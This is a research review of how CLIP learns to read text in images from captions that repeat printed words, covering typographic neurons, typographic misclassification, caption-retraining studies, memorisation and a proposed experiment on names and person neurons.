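Many web captions repeat words printed in their images, such as the title on a book cover or the slogan on a mug. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) define a parrot caption as one that shares at least one word with the text in its image. CLIP can match such a caption to its image by reading the text, without recognising anything else in the picture. This may explain why some of CLIP's neurons respond to printed words.

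### Twenty white mugs

Suppose a batch contains photographs of 20 white mugs with different slogans, and each caption gives the slogan followed by "mug". An image encoder that recognises mugs but can't read gives all 20 photographs roughly the same embedding. Even if it rules out every other caption in the batch, its loss on the mugs is about ln 20, or 3.0 per image. An encoder that can read the slogans can bring the loss close to zero.

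An image encoder can match printed words to a caption without understanding them. For example, one LAION-2B caption describes a mug with the slogan "Best Sheep Trainer Alive". To match the photograph with the caption, the encoder only has to turn the printed letters into an embedding close to the one the text encoder produces for the same letters, which it can do without representing what a sheep looks like.

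Other image-caption pairs can link the printed word to the animal. If a photograph of sheep has the caption "sheep in a field", the text encoder processes the word "sheep" both in that caption and in the caption of the image with the printed word. An image feature that responds to both the printed word and the animal would then help CLIP match both pairs. This is a plausible origin for multimodal neurons, although the loss doesn't require a single neuron to respond to both.

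### Two billion LAION images

Lin and colleagues ran a text-recognition program on the images in LAION-2B and compared the words it found with the captions. They did the same for CC12M, the smaller dataset whose makers replaced people's names with a placeholder.

| | LAION-2B | CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 1.99 billion | 9.2 million |
| Images containing text | 54.6% | 37.1% |
| Caption words also in the image, exact match | 15.4% | 6.2% |
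| Caption words also in the image, approximate match | 30.5% | 16.8% |

About 664 million LAION-2B images had a parrot caption. That is 61% of the images with text and a third of all the images. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 90%, which doesn't fit its own table.)

The exact count misses words that the program misread, while the approximate count may include different words with similar spellings. The matching procedure also doesn't exclude common words, so a caption counts as a parrot caption even if "the" is the only word it shares with the image. Training on some of the 664 million captions therefore does little to teach a model to read. Other captions, especially those for book covers, posters and event logos, consist almost entirely of printed words.

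Parrot captions also make it harder to count how often a person appears in the training data. A poster's caption may include a singer's name because the name is printed on the poster, whether or not the singer's face appears. This image-caption pair adds to the number of captions that mention the singer, but it may teach CLIP only what the printed name looks like.

### Painting out the words

To measure how much printed text affects CLIP's scores, Lin and colleagues painted over the text in LAION-2B images and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. They then scored each image against its original caption with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Painting over part of an image could lower the score by removing detail, so they also painted over random areas, using the outlines of text from other images.

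| Images | Average score |
|---|---|
| Images without text | 0.322 |
| Images with text, unchanged | 0.336 |
| All text painted out | 0.297 |
| Random areas of similar shape painted out | 0.326 |
| Only words shared with the caption painted out | 0.299 |
| Random areas shaped like shared words painted out | 0.334 |

Painting out the text lowered the average score by 0.038, while painting out random areas lowered it by 0.010. At CLIP's lowest temperature, the difference of 0.029 would reduce the odds of the right caption against another by a factor of about 17, if the other caption's score stayed the same.

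Most of the effect came from words that the captions repeated. Removing only those words lowered the score almost as much as removing all the text. For some images, removing the text raised the score, which suggests that a watermark or an unrelated name had been lowering it.

These results may overstate how much CLIP relies on text in ordinary web images, because LAION's makers kept only pairs that CLIP scored highly. Some of the images with text probably passed because of that text. CC12M's makers didn't filter with CLIP, and removing all the text from its images lowered the average score over the whole dataset by only 0.011. But only 37% of CC12M's images contain text, so if the scores of the other images didn't change, the average drop for images with text was about 0.03, not much smaller than in LAION-2B. Lin and colleagues gave no random-area comparison for CC12M, so part of that drop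 may come from the painting itself.

### Training with more or fewer parrot captions

The painting test shows that a finished CLIP model uses printed text. To test where this ability comes from, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on different subsets of LAION-2B, each with 3 million or 12 million pairs. The ResNet-50 versions classified the following percentages of ImageNet photographs correctly:

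| Training pairs | 3 million | 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4 | 36.0 |
| Images without text | 22.8 | 40.9 |
| Images with text | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| Images with text, no caption words printed | 19.3 | 34.9 |
| Images with text, at least 30% of caption words printed | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Images with text, all caption words printed | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Text in the images did little harm when the captions didn't repeat it. With 12 million such pairs, the model scored 34.9%, almost as high as with randomly selected pairs. When the captions consisted entirely of words printed in the images, accuracy fell to 1.7%, so the model had learned very little about what objects look like.

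The models trained on images with text were the best at matching a caption word with a picture of the same word on a plain background. In a similar experiment with 3 million CC12M pairs, the average similarity between the printed word and the caption was 0.220 after training on images with text, 0.186 with a random selection and 0.121 with images in which the program had found no text. However, training on captions with a larger share of printed words didn't keep improving this score. Lin and colleagues suggest that those captions were shorter on average, which would have given the models fewer words to learn from.

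Average similarity is an imperfect measure of reading, because some models may give higher similarities to all pairs, including wrong ones. But a question-answering test supports the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues also trained BLIP, a related model, on 3 million pairs at a time. On questions that required reading text in an image, it scored 19.1% after training on images with text, 15.4% with a random selection and 13.7% with images without text.

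Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the images rather than the captions, because images whose captions repeat every printed word are likely to include more posters and book covers, and fewer photographs of the animals and objects in ImageNet. A cleaner test would keep the same images and remove only the repeated words from their captions.

CLIP can learn to recognise objects from images with little printed text, though. Lin and colleagues trained another model on 107 million LAION-2B pairs whose images had no detected text. It scored 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which was trained on about four times as many pairs. The average similarity for printed words was 0.163 for Lin and colleagues' model and 0.317 for OpenAI's.

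### When CLIP chooses the training data

Like LAION-400M, LAION-2B contains only pairs that passed a CLIP filter, which for LAION-2B was OpenAI's model with a similarity cut-off of 0.28. Suppose a photograph and its caption would score 0.265 from the objects alone, and a printed word that also appears in the caption adds 0.03. The pair passes with 0.295, but it would fail if the word were not printed in the photograph. The filter therefore favours parrot captions, and training on the surviving pairs rewards a new model more for reading printed text. If that model is then used to filter the next dataset, this bias can grow.

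Keeping only higher-scoring pairs could make the problem worse. Lin and colleagues grouped image-caption pairs by how much the score fell when they painted out the text in the image. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had an average original score of 0.376, but a ResNet-50 trained on 3 million of them classified only 0.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Pairs whose score rose without the text had an average original score of 0.319, and the model trained on those classified 18.1% correctly.

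OpenCLIP is an open-source project that trains CLIP models on public data. Its ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B had an average similarity of 0.368 for printed words, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's version, as expected from the feedback loop. The lower share of repeated words in CC12M also fits the feedback loop. But LAION-2B is about five times as large as OpenAI's dataset, which could also have raised the similarity. In CC12M, a placeholder replaces people's names in captions, so a printed name can't match the caption. This would lower the share of repeated words even without any difference in filtering.

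The loop also can't be the original source of CLIP's ability to read, because OpenAI selected CLIP's training pairs with text queries rather than CLIP scores. Lin and colleagues tested another model, trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered web pairs, and measured an average similarity of 0.338. Ordinary web captions already contain enough printed words to teach reading, and filtering with CLIP probably adds to the effect.

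### Neurons for words and for strings of letters

Goh and colleagues found a multimodal neuron that responds to the colour yellow and to the printed words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Another responds to waste containers and to the printed words "trash" and "garbage". Training on a mixture of parrot captions and ordinary captions would favour such neurons, because the same caption word would appear with lettering in some images and with the object in others.

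Typographic neurons fit a simpler kind of matching, in which CLIP only has to copy the letters. The "-ing" neuron seems to respond more strongly the fewer letters have to be added, removed or changed to turn the printed string into "-ing". It works with different font sizes and with rotated text. Goh and colleagues suspect that typographic neurons help CLIP represent the letters of text it can't fully read. This could be useful for rare names and slogans, and it may also contribute to neurons that combine similarly spelled concepts, such as the one for Philadelphia and Philip.

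CLIP's representation of a printed word mixes spelling and meaning. In RN50x4, the nearest neighbours of the printed word "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". In an older set of word embeddings learned from text alone, the nearest neighbours were other countries, such as Austria and Belgium. Goh and colleagues could sometimes do arithmetic with printed words, such as subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" to get "queen", but only after they left out the neurons for letter strings.

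*Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (Park, Chun and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP learns to match letters before it connects them with what they describe. The researchers trained ViT-B/16 models on DataComp-1B, a public set of 1.4 billion image-text pairs from the web, and tested them at regular intervals during training with 3,000 captions. Each caption was paired with a picture of the scene it described and another image with the caption printed in it.

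The models recognised objects from early in training, but they suddenly began to match printed captions with the right text after about 200 million training examples. By the end of training, they chose the right caption first more than 70% of the time. They matched the printed caption with a picture of the scene only about 10% of the time, and this ability appeared later. A larger model reached about 20%.

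Park and colleagues suggest that the second task is harder because the contrastive loss compares images with captions, never with other images. CLIP can connect the printed caption with the scene only through text. But the test used whole sentences, and a model might connect a single printed word such as "sheep" with the animal much more easily. Park and colleagues also didn't look at individual neurons, so the order in which typographic and multimodal neurons develop is unknown.

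Because these neurons respond to printed words, a misleading word in a picture can change how CLIP classifies it. When Goh and colleagues put the word "trash" in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the CLIP model RN50x4 classified 95.4% of them as waste containers.

### Other languages and scripts

OpenAI filtered CLIP's training captions to keep only English ones, but some neurons respond to words in other languages. A neuron for positive messages responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and also to "Selamat", an Indonesian word used in congratulations. Words in scripts such as Arabic, Chinese and Japanese activate the neuron for the corresponding region, even though CLIP doesn't seem to represent their meaning.

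English captions would produce this pattern. Someone who captions a photograph of a Tokyo street in English is likely to mention Tokyo or Japan, but is unlikely to copy the Japanese words on a shop sign. The characters then help CLIP predict the region, but the caption doesn't include their meaning. But an English caption for a greeting card with "Merci" printed on it could easily repeat the word.

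Goh and colleagues suggested two explanations for the difference. More text in Latin-alphabet languages may have passed through the English filter, or a model that has already learned an alphabet may need fewer examples to learn another language that uses it. Outsiders can't tell which is right without OpenAI's captions. With public data, they could count the foreign words in the captions and test whether CLIP interprets Latin-alphabet words more accurately than equally common words in other scripts.

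### Where CLIP reads

Recent work has located parts of CLIP that carry printed text to the final embedding. In *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues added a wrong class name to ImageNet photographs and trained simple classifiers to identify the added word from each layer of several Vision Transformers. The classifiers did poorly on the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and were more than 99% accurate at the last layer. Information about the objects built up more gradually.

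Hufe and colleagues then ranked the attention heads by how much of their attention fell on the text. Starting from the top of the list, they switched off heads one at a time and kept a head off if this reduced the effect of the misleading words. They switched off at most 10.1% of the heads. Accuracy on photographs with misleading words rose by 17 to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than one point.

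This is good evidence that these heads help printed words influence the embedding. It doesn't show that these heads alone process the text, because the researchers blocked only what the heads added to the vector that summarises the image. The vectors for individual image patches could still contain information about the text.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what such heads represent. Using five CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, they learned a separate set of sparse features for each attention head in the last fifth of the layers. In some heads, the images that activated a feature most strongly shared a recognisable subject, such as mallards, while in others they had little in common except similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor".

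Someone who ignored the lettering could easily mistake one of these features for a polysemantic one, so it is worth checking a neuron's top images for shared letters before deciding that the images are unrelated or accepting a label as broad as MILAN's "text".

When Liu and colleagues stopped the text-reading heads from using the image patches, average accuracy on one set of images with misleading text rose from 45.6% to 82.4%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by one percentage point.

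Neither study traces the heads to the training data. *Dyslexify* attributes the weakness to CLIP's reliance on text in training, and the 2026 study attributes it to the contrastive objective, but neither compares models trained on different captions. Lin and colleagues did change the training data, but they measured only the models' outputs. They released the model they trained on images without detected text, so researchers could look for the same heads in it. If the heads were missing or much weaker, that would connect them to the training data. *Dyslexify* and the 2026 study examined Vision Transformers, so their results may not apply to the ResNet neurons that Goh and colleagues described.

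### Learning to read without captions

If parrot captions teach CLIP to read, a model trained on the same images without captions should read less well. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Data or Language Supervision* by training two models on the same 10 million DataComp images, one with CLIP's method and the other with DINO, which learns from images alone by comparing altered versions of the same picture. Both models recognised ImageNet classes about equally well. After the researchers connected each to a language model, the CLIP version answered 47.5% of questions about text in images correctly, compared with 40.0% for the DINO version. The two versions performed almost equally on questions about documents and charts.

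The images themselves can also teach a model a great deal about text. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained larger models on two billion images from MetaCLIP's data and tested them on questions about text and charts:

| Training images | Captions used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All images | Yes (CLIP) | 36.1 |
| All images | No | 26.8 |
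| The 50.3% with text | No | 33.2 |
| The 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | No | 40.4 |

With the full set of images, the model trained with captions did much better than the one trained without them. But a model trained without captions did better when the training images were only charts, tables and documents. A model can therefore learn to represent text without captions, although captions help when most of the training images show other things.

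A model may distinguish printed words without connecting them to their meanings. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested for this connection in models trained without captions. They printed each word on 96 photographs and, from the embedding of each image, subtracted the embedding of a version with scrambled lettering, which left a direction for the word. They then checked which other words had similar directions.

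In the two largest versions of DINOv3, a recent successor to DINO, 60% of country names had their capital among the ten nearest words, compared with 55% in a small CLIP model. CLIP did better with synonyms, at 20% compared with 6% and 10% for the two DINOv3 models. One of the DINOv3 models also linked words to photographs, with the right ImageNet class among the ten closest of 1,000 for 64.5% of the class names tested, compared with 85.5% in CLIP.

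This weakens the argument that only captions can connect a printed word with the thing it names. DINOv3's training images came mainly from public Instagram posts, where printed words may appear beside the things they name or next to related words. Gjølbye and colleagues couldn't determine which of these pairings mattered. They also studied directions rather than individual neurons, so they didn't show that DINOv3 has multimodal neurons.

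For models of CLIP's size, captions still seem to make a large difference. Eight of the models trained without captions did no better than an untrained network at grouping words by meaning. One of these had a billion parameters and was trained on MetaCLIP's web images, the same kind of images that CLIP models learn from.

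## Retraining with different captions to test cause and effect

To show that captions cause a neuron's responses, researchers have to change the captions and keep the rest of the training the same. Several groups have retrained CLIP in roughly this way, but they mostly measured accuracy or studied the final embedding. No one seems to have removed a person's name from the captions and published what happened to that person's neuron.

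### Why released models can't isolate captions

Two released CLIP models usually differ in their captions, their training images and the size of their training sets, and often in the network itself. Crabbé and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M averaged 6.4 Broden concepts per direction, compared with 5.3 for one trained on CC12M. The difference could come from the captions, since CC12M's makers masked people's names, or from the images, since YFCC-15M's Flickr photographs differ from other web images. The choice of network matters far more. With OpenAI's data, a ResNet-50 averaged 3.0 concepts per direction and a ViT-B/16 averaged 14.5.

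Such comparisons can mislead, as an earlier debate about CLIP shows. CLIP lost much less accuracy than older models on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches of ImageNet objects. Its captions could explain this, but Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that CLIP also had more training images, more varied ones, a different loss and text prompts at test time. To separate these causes, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs to make ImageNet-Captions. They trained one network with the text and another with class labels on the same photographs. Training with the text didn't make the network any more robust, and they concluded that CLIP's advantage came almost entirely from the variety of its images.

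### Titles, descriptions and tags

ImageNet-Captions also lets researchers change the text while keeping the images almost the same. Fang and colleagues trained one CLIP ResNet-50 on the photographs' titles, another on titles and descriptions, and a third on titles, descriptions and tags. They dropped photographs with empty captions, which left between 459,000 and 464,000 photographs in each version.

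Crabbé and colleagues then counted how many of Broden's 1,197 concepts each model encoded. For each concept, they took equal numbers of images with and without it and ranked them along one direction in the final embedding. They scored the ranking by its average precision,

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

where $P$ is the number of images that show the concept and $r_k$ is the rank of the $k$th of them. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. If three of six images show a horse and they rank 1st, 2nd and 4th, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.92. The researchers counted a concept as encoded if at least one direction scored 0.9 or more, and other thresholds between 0.8 and 0.95 led to the same conclusions.

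The models trained on titles, or on titles and descriptions, encoded many more concepts than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's class labels. The model trained on titles, descriptions and tags encoded barely more than the ResNet-50.

| Captions | Concepts per direction | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Titles | 10.5 | 25% |
| Titles and descriptions | 10.5 | 27% |
| Titles, descriptions and tags | 4.5 | 28% |

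Adding tags lowered the number of concepts but not the accuracy, so a model can get better at naming ImageNet classes while encoding fewer of the concepts labeled in Broden. Wen and colleagues also trained CLIP on ImageNet-Captions and found that fuller text improved accuracy.

Crabbé and colleagues suggest that the tags made the text less varied. Fang and colleagues' figures fit this explanation, since the tags contain the ImageNet class name for 73.8% of the photographs, compared with 51.6% for titles and 28.9% for descriptions. A caption with tags is therefore closer to a class label. Training on class labels also reduced the number of concepts in CoCa, a relative of CLIP. When Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned one CoCa model on ImageNet, the number of Broden concepts it encoded fell from 674 to 530.

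The comparison with the label-trained ResNet-50 is weaker than it looks, because that network was trained on all of ImageNet, nearly three times as many photographs, with a different loss. The comparison between the three caption versions is much better controlled, but it includes only one model per version, so nobody knows how much the counts would vary between runs.

The choice of directions is another problem. Crabbé and colleagues derived them from the text encoder's embeddings of the ImageNet class names. The text encoder is also trained on the captions, so adding tags could change which directions the researchers tested even if the image encoder stayed the same.

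Each direction also combines many neurons, so a higher count doesn't mean that the model has more neurons that respond to a single concept. Broden has no labels for particular people, so a model could gain or lose representations of every celebrity without any change in its count.

### Taking a word out of the captions

One published experiment comes close to removing a concept's name from captions, but the words it removed named a picture's style. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* trained CLIP on photographs and pictures in other styles, including sketches, paintings and very simple line drawings known as quickdraw. In one version, half of the captions for these pictures named the style, as in "a sketch of a dog", and the rest used neutral wording such as "an image of a dog". In the other, all of them were neutral.

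When some captions named the style, the embeddings of quickdraw pictures formed a group clearly separate from the other styles. Without the style words, the groups overlapped much more. This supports the argument about the two politicians at a podium, since the final embedding separated the pictures more when the captions distinguished their styles.

The neurons in earlier layers still processed quickdraw pictures differently, even in the model trained without style words. For each class and style, the researchers found the neurons with the largest effect on the model's answers. Quickdraw pictures shared fewer of these neurons with other styles than the other styles shared with one another. The model also remained almost unable to recognise quickdraw pictures of classes it had seen only in other styles, with an accuracy of 0.7%, compared with 1.7% when some captions named the style.

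Removing a person's name might therefore make the final embedding less specific without removing the person's neuron from an earlier layer. But a line drawing looks so unlike a photograph that a network may need different neurons just to process it, whereas two politicians at podiums look much alike. The researchers also compared neurons only in the model trained without style words, so they can't tell whether the style words had separated the neurons further.

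Similarly, obscuring something in the training images doesn't guarantee that no neuron will respond to it. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced the labelling method MILAN, reports neurons sensitive to human faces even though the training data was designed to obscure faces.

Researchers can also move words to the wrong images instead of removing them. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) trained CLIP from scratch on ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images with three sets of captions. The first set used either the image's class, such as "husky", or a broader category, such as "dog". The second used only the class. The third shuffled the broader categories among the images but kept the number of captions per category the same.

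The text embeddings followed the hierarchy of categories best when the broader names were paired with the right images. They followed it less well with class names alone, and poorly after the shuffle. The shuffle didn't change the word counts, so they can't explain its effect. But this result concerns the text encoder, and the image encoder's neurons may not have changed in the same way.

*Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining* (2023) trained models on captions that kept names, left them out or replaced them with general words. It tested how well the models located and detected objects, not what their neurons responded to.

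*VLMs Need Words* (2026) taught models new names for unfamiliar shapes. The names were random strings, first names such as "Mary" or ordinary words such as "cup". Afterwards, classifiers trained on the models' internal activations became more accurate. The improvement appeared in every layer of Qwen, but results varied sharply between layers of Gemma. This suggests that even an arbitrary name can help a model represent the thing it names, although some of the gain could come from extra practice with the shapes. Both models generate text, so the result may not carry over to CLIP's image encoder.

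### Descriptive and consistent captions

Captions can also differ in how fully and consistently they describe a picture. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) compared CLIP with SimCLR, which learns without captions by matching altered versions of the same picture. The researchers trained both on the same images with the same type of image encoder. To test them, they trained simple classifiers on the encoders' outputs and averaged their accuracy over 12 recognition tasks. For some CLIP models, they replaced the original captions with ones written by BLIP.

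| Training images | CLIP, original captions | CLIP, BLIP captions | SimCLR, no captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 from CC3M | 53.1 | 53.7 | 55.9 |
| 100,000 from YFCC | 34.7 | 54.8 | 55.5 |
| 500,000 from YFCC | 58.8 | 61.8 | 55.4 |

With 100,000 YFCC images, changing only the captions raised accuracy by 20 points. Many of the original captions were titles that barely described the picture. With 500,000 images, the gain was only 3 points, so a larger training set made up for much of what the original captions lacked. A small retraining experiment could therefore make captions seem more important than they are in a model the size of OpenAI's.

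To study wording on its own, Santurkar and colleagues built captions for COCO photographs from lists of the objects in them. Models trained on captions that mentioned every object and always used the same word for it had an average accuracy of 59.2%. Mentioning only some of the objects lowered this to 57.7%, and also switching between synonyms lowered it to 56.6%. When the researchers gave each photograph five captions of this last kind and picked one at random each time the photograph appeared in training, accuracy rose to 58.9%.

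Captions may also refer to the same politician by full name, surname, nickname or office. These results suggest that this variation makes learning harder, and that several captions per photograph would help the model link these terms to the same person.

But captions that describe objects well can still fail to identify people. COCO's caption writers were told not to use proper names, and CC3M's captions contain almost none. Better accuracy on flowers, cars and pets therefore doesn't show that a model has more neurons for particular people.

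### Shuffled captions and memorisation

A model can also learn a caption that has nothing to do with its picture. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measured this by training two CLIP models on mostly the same COCO data. One model, $f$, saw a set of 5,000 candidate pairs that the other, $g$, did not. For an image $I$ and its caption $T$, the memorisation score is

$$\text{CLIPMem}(I,T)=A_f(I,T)-A_g(I,T)$$

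where $A$ is the similarity of the image and caption, minus the average similarity of each to unrelated captions or images. A pair that any good model would match scores near zero, because $g$ matches it too. The researchers rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1.

They then shuffled the captions among 500 of the 5,000 candidate pairs and trained $f$ again. The average score was 0.586 for the shuffled pairs and 0.440 for the correct ones. Without shuffling, the average had been 0.438, so the wrong captions hardly affected the other pairs.

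If a photograph of a surfer has a caption about a bathroom, nothing the model learns from other photographs helps it match the two, so it has to learn that pair individually. Part of the difference also comes from the score itself, because the model $g$ gives a wrong pair a low similarity, which leaves $f$ more room to improve.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far individual neurons memorised single training examples rather than responding to groups of similar ones. Neurons in CLIP's early layers mostly responded to groups, while those in later layers memorised single examples more. DINO, trained on COCO without captions, memorised more than CLIP in its early layers and less in its later ones. The neurons that memorised most were mainly in CLIP's early layers at first and in its later layers towards the end of training.

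This is a concern for research on concept neurons, which usually focuses on late layers. If the training set contains only a few photographs of a minor celebrity, a neuron might respond to one of those photographs rather than to the person. Testing the neuron on copies of that photograph would make it look like a person neuron, so researchers should use photographs from other occasions. Wang and colleagues didn't report the neuron results separately for the shuffled pairs, so it isn't known whether wrong captions produce more neurons that respond to a single photograph.

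Web data contains many mismatched image-caption pairs, and a model can memorise them after training on them only once. Wang and colleagues trained CLIP on about seven million YFCC pairs, using each pair once, and the most memorised captions included one that ended "Sent from my Palm Pre".

Removing up to the 100 most memorised pairs from COCO and retraining gave higher ImageNet accuracy than removing random pairs. Somewhere between 400 and 800 removals, accuracy became lower than with random removal. The researchers suggest that wrong captions harm the model but unusual examples help it learn rare things. A filter that removes too many memorised pairs might therefore also remove the few useful photographs of a rarely pictured person.

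### Do machine-written captions teach more concepts?

Machine-written captions mention more objects, but a model trained on them may not learn more concepts. In *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation*, machine-written captions raised the average number of counted objects per caption from about 0.08 to 2.3, but the number of different objects in a batch of 16,384 captions rose much less, from about 300 to 430.

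Those figures imply about 1,300 mentions per batch in the original captions and 38,000 in the machine-written ones. The average object that appeared in a batch therefore went from about 4 mentions to 88. If Schrodi and colleagues are right, this should help CLIP learn ordinary objects. But the study trained only the text encoder, so it can't show whether the image encoder would have learned more.

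*Role-SynthCLIP* (2025) criticises earlier machine-captioning methods for producing repetitive and shallow descriptions. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to write new captions for COCO, the results were only slightly more alike than the human captions. Models trained on either kind had similar accuracy and memorisation. However, GPT-3.5 received the original caption and a list of numbers representing the image, not the image itself, so it was mostly rewriting what a person had already written.

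Crabbé and colleagues suggested using multimodal models to write different kinds of captions for the same images, then counting the concepts encoded by a model trained on each kind. No published study seems to have done this. If the machine-written captions describe objects but omit names, the model trained on them will probably encode more Broden concepts and fewer recognisable people. A fair count would therefore need images labelled with people's names as well as Broden.

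### An experiment with and without names

Hintersdorf and colleagues did part of the missing experiment when they added 100 named actors to CC3M, but they didn't train matching models without the names or look for concept neurons.

To complete the experiment, researchers could use 75 photographs of each of the 100 actors and randomly divide the actors into two groups of 50. In version A, the captions would name the actors in one group and use the word "actor" for those in the other. Version B would use the same photographs but switch which group is named. The researchers would need to remove film titles and other clues from all the actors' captions, and leave out photographs with the actor's name printed in them.

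For each run, the researchers would give versions A and B the same starting weights and show them the images in the same order. They would train both the image and text encoders from scratch, because a pretrained text encoder could bring in knowledge about the actors that the new captions were meant to leave out. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect when they cut some ImageNet classes to one training image or none. CLIP failed on those classes when it was trained from scratch but did much better with a text encoder that had already learned from other data.

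The probe set should include new photographs of every actor in similar settings, taken on occasions that the training photographs don't cover. Researchers would use half of the photographs to find the neuron that best separates each actor from the other 99, and measure its AUROC on the other half. If $A_{rp}$ is that score for actor $p$ in run $r$, the average effect of the name over $R$ runs is

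$$\Delta=\frac{1}{100R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{p=1}^{100}\left(A_{rp}^{\text{named}}-A_{rp}^{\text{unnamed}}\right)$$

They should also train a linear classifier on the whole layer to recognise each actor, because a name could help the encoder recognise someone without producing a neuron dedicated to that person.

Training the pair of models ten times, with different starting weights each time, would show how much the results depend on chance. If names had no effect, there would be a 1 in 1,024 chance that the average score was higher with names in all ten pairs. With three pairs, the chance would be 1 in 8.

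To see what happened to a neuron, the researchers would have to find its counterpart in the other model. Starting both models from the same weights makes neurons in the same position more likely to be similar, but doesn't guarantee it. A safer method is to run the same images through both models and match the neurons whose activations are most strongly correlated. The researchers should do this at several points during training, since *Sparse CLIP* found that some features changed their subject completely along the way. They should also compare models trained on the same captions from different starting weights, to learn how often neurons fail to match even when the captions don't change.

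Sparse autoencoders would make the matching harder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model activations with different random seeds. In one case, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that did not recur mostly responded to rare surface patterns. A feature for a rare name might easily be one of these, so its absence from one autoencoder would prove little.

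### What the results would mean

The main comparison has four possible outcomes:

| Effect of names on the best neuron | Effect of names on the whole-layer classifier | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improves | Names help the encoder tell people apart, and single neurons carry some of that information |
| No change | Improves | Names add information, but the encoder spreads it over several neurons |
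| Improves | No change | The encoder can tell people apart without names, but names affect how it stores them |
| No change | No change | Names make little difference to the image encoder in this setting |

The last outcome would be informative only if some of the named actors had clear neurons. Seventy-five photographs may be enough for a model to learn a name but too few for a neuron to form. If no actor had a neuron in any model, the researchers would have to add photographs and try again.

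A few more caption versions would help to explain a positive result. The researchers could consistently replace each real name with a made-up one. If the made-up names worked equally well, any consistent label would be enough. They could also shuffle the real names among the actors' photographs. This would keep the number of captions with each name the same, so if the effect disappeared, it must depend on pairing each name with the right face. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the model would memorise some of the wrong pairs, which is another reason to test it on new photographs.

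Another version could test whether the share of named photographs matters more than their number. One model would be trained on 25 photographs of an actor, each captioned with the actor's name. Another would be trained on the same 25 plus 50 more captioned "actor". A weaker neuron for the actor in the second model would support Schrodi and colleagues' argument.

The experiment could also test where multimodal neurons come from. Both versions would include posters that show an actor's name but not the face, with the name in the caption. In one version, the captions for the actor's photographs would also give the name, and in the other they would say only "actor". If a neuron responded to both the face and the printed name only in the first version, the shared word in the captions would explain the link.

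The same method works for other subjects. CC12M keeps brand names, so researchers could replace "Chevrolet" with "car" in half of the runs and look for a Chevrolet neuron in every trained model. Given Santurkar and colleagues' result with 500,000 images, it would also be worth repeating at least a few pairs of runs on a much larger dataset, in case the effect of the captions shrinks there too.
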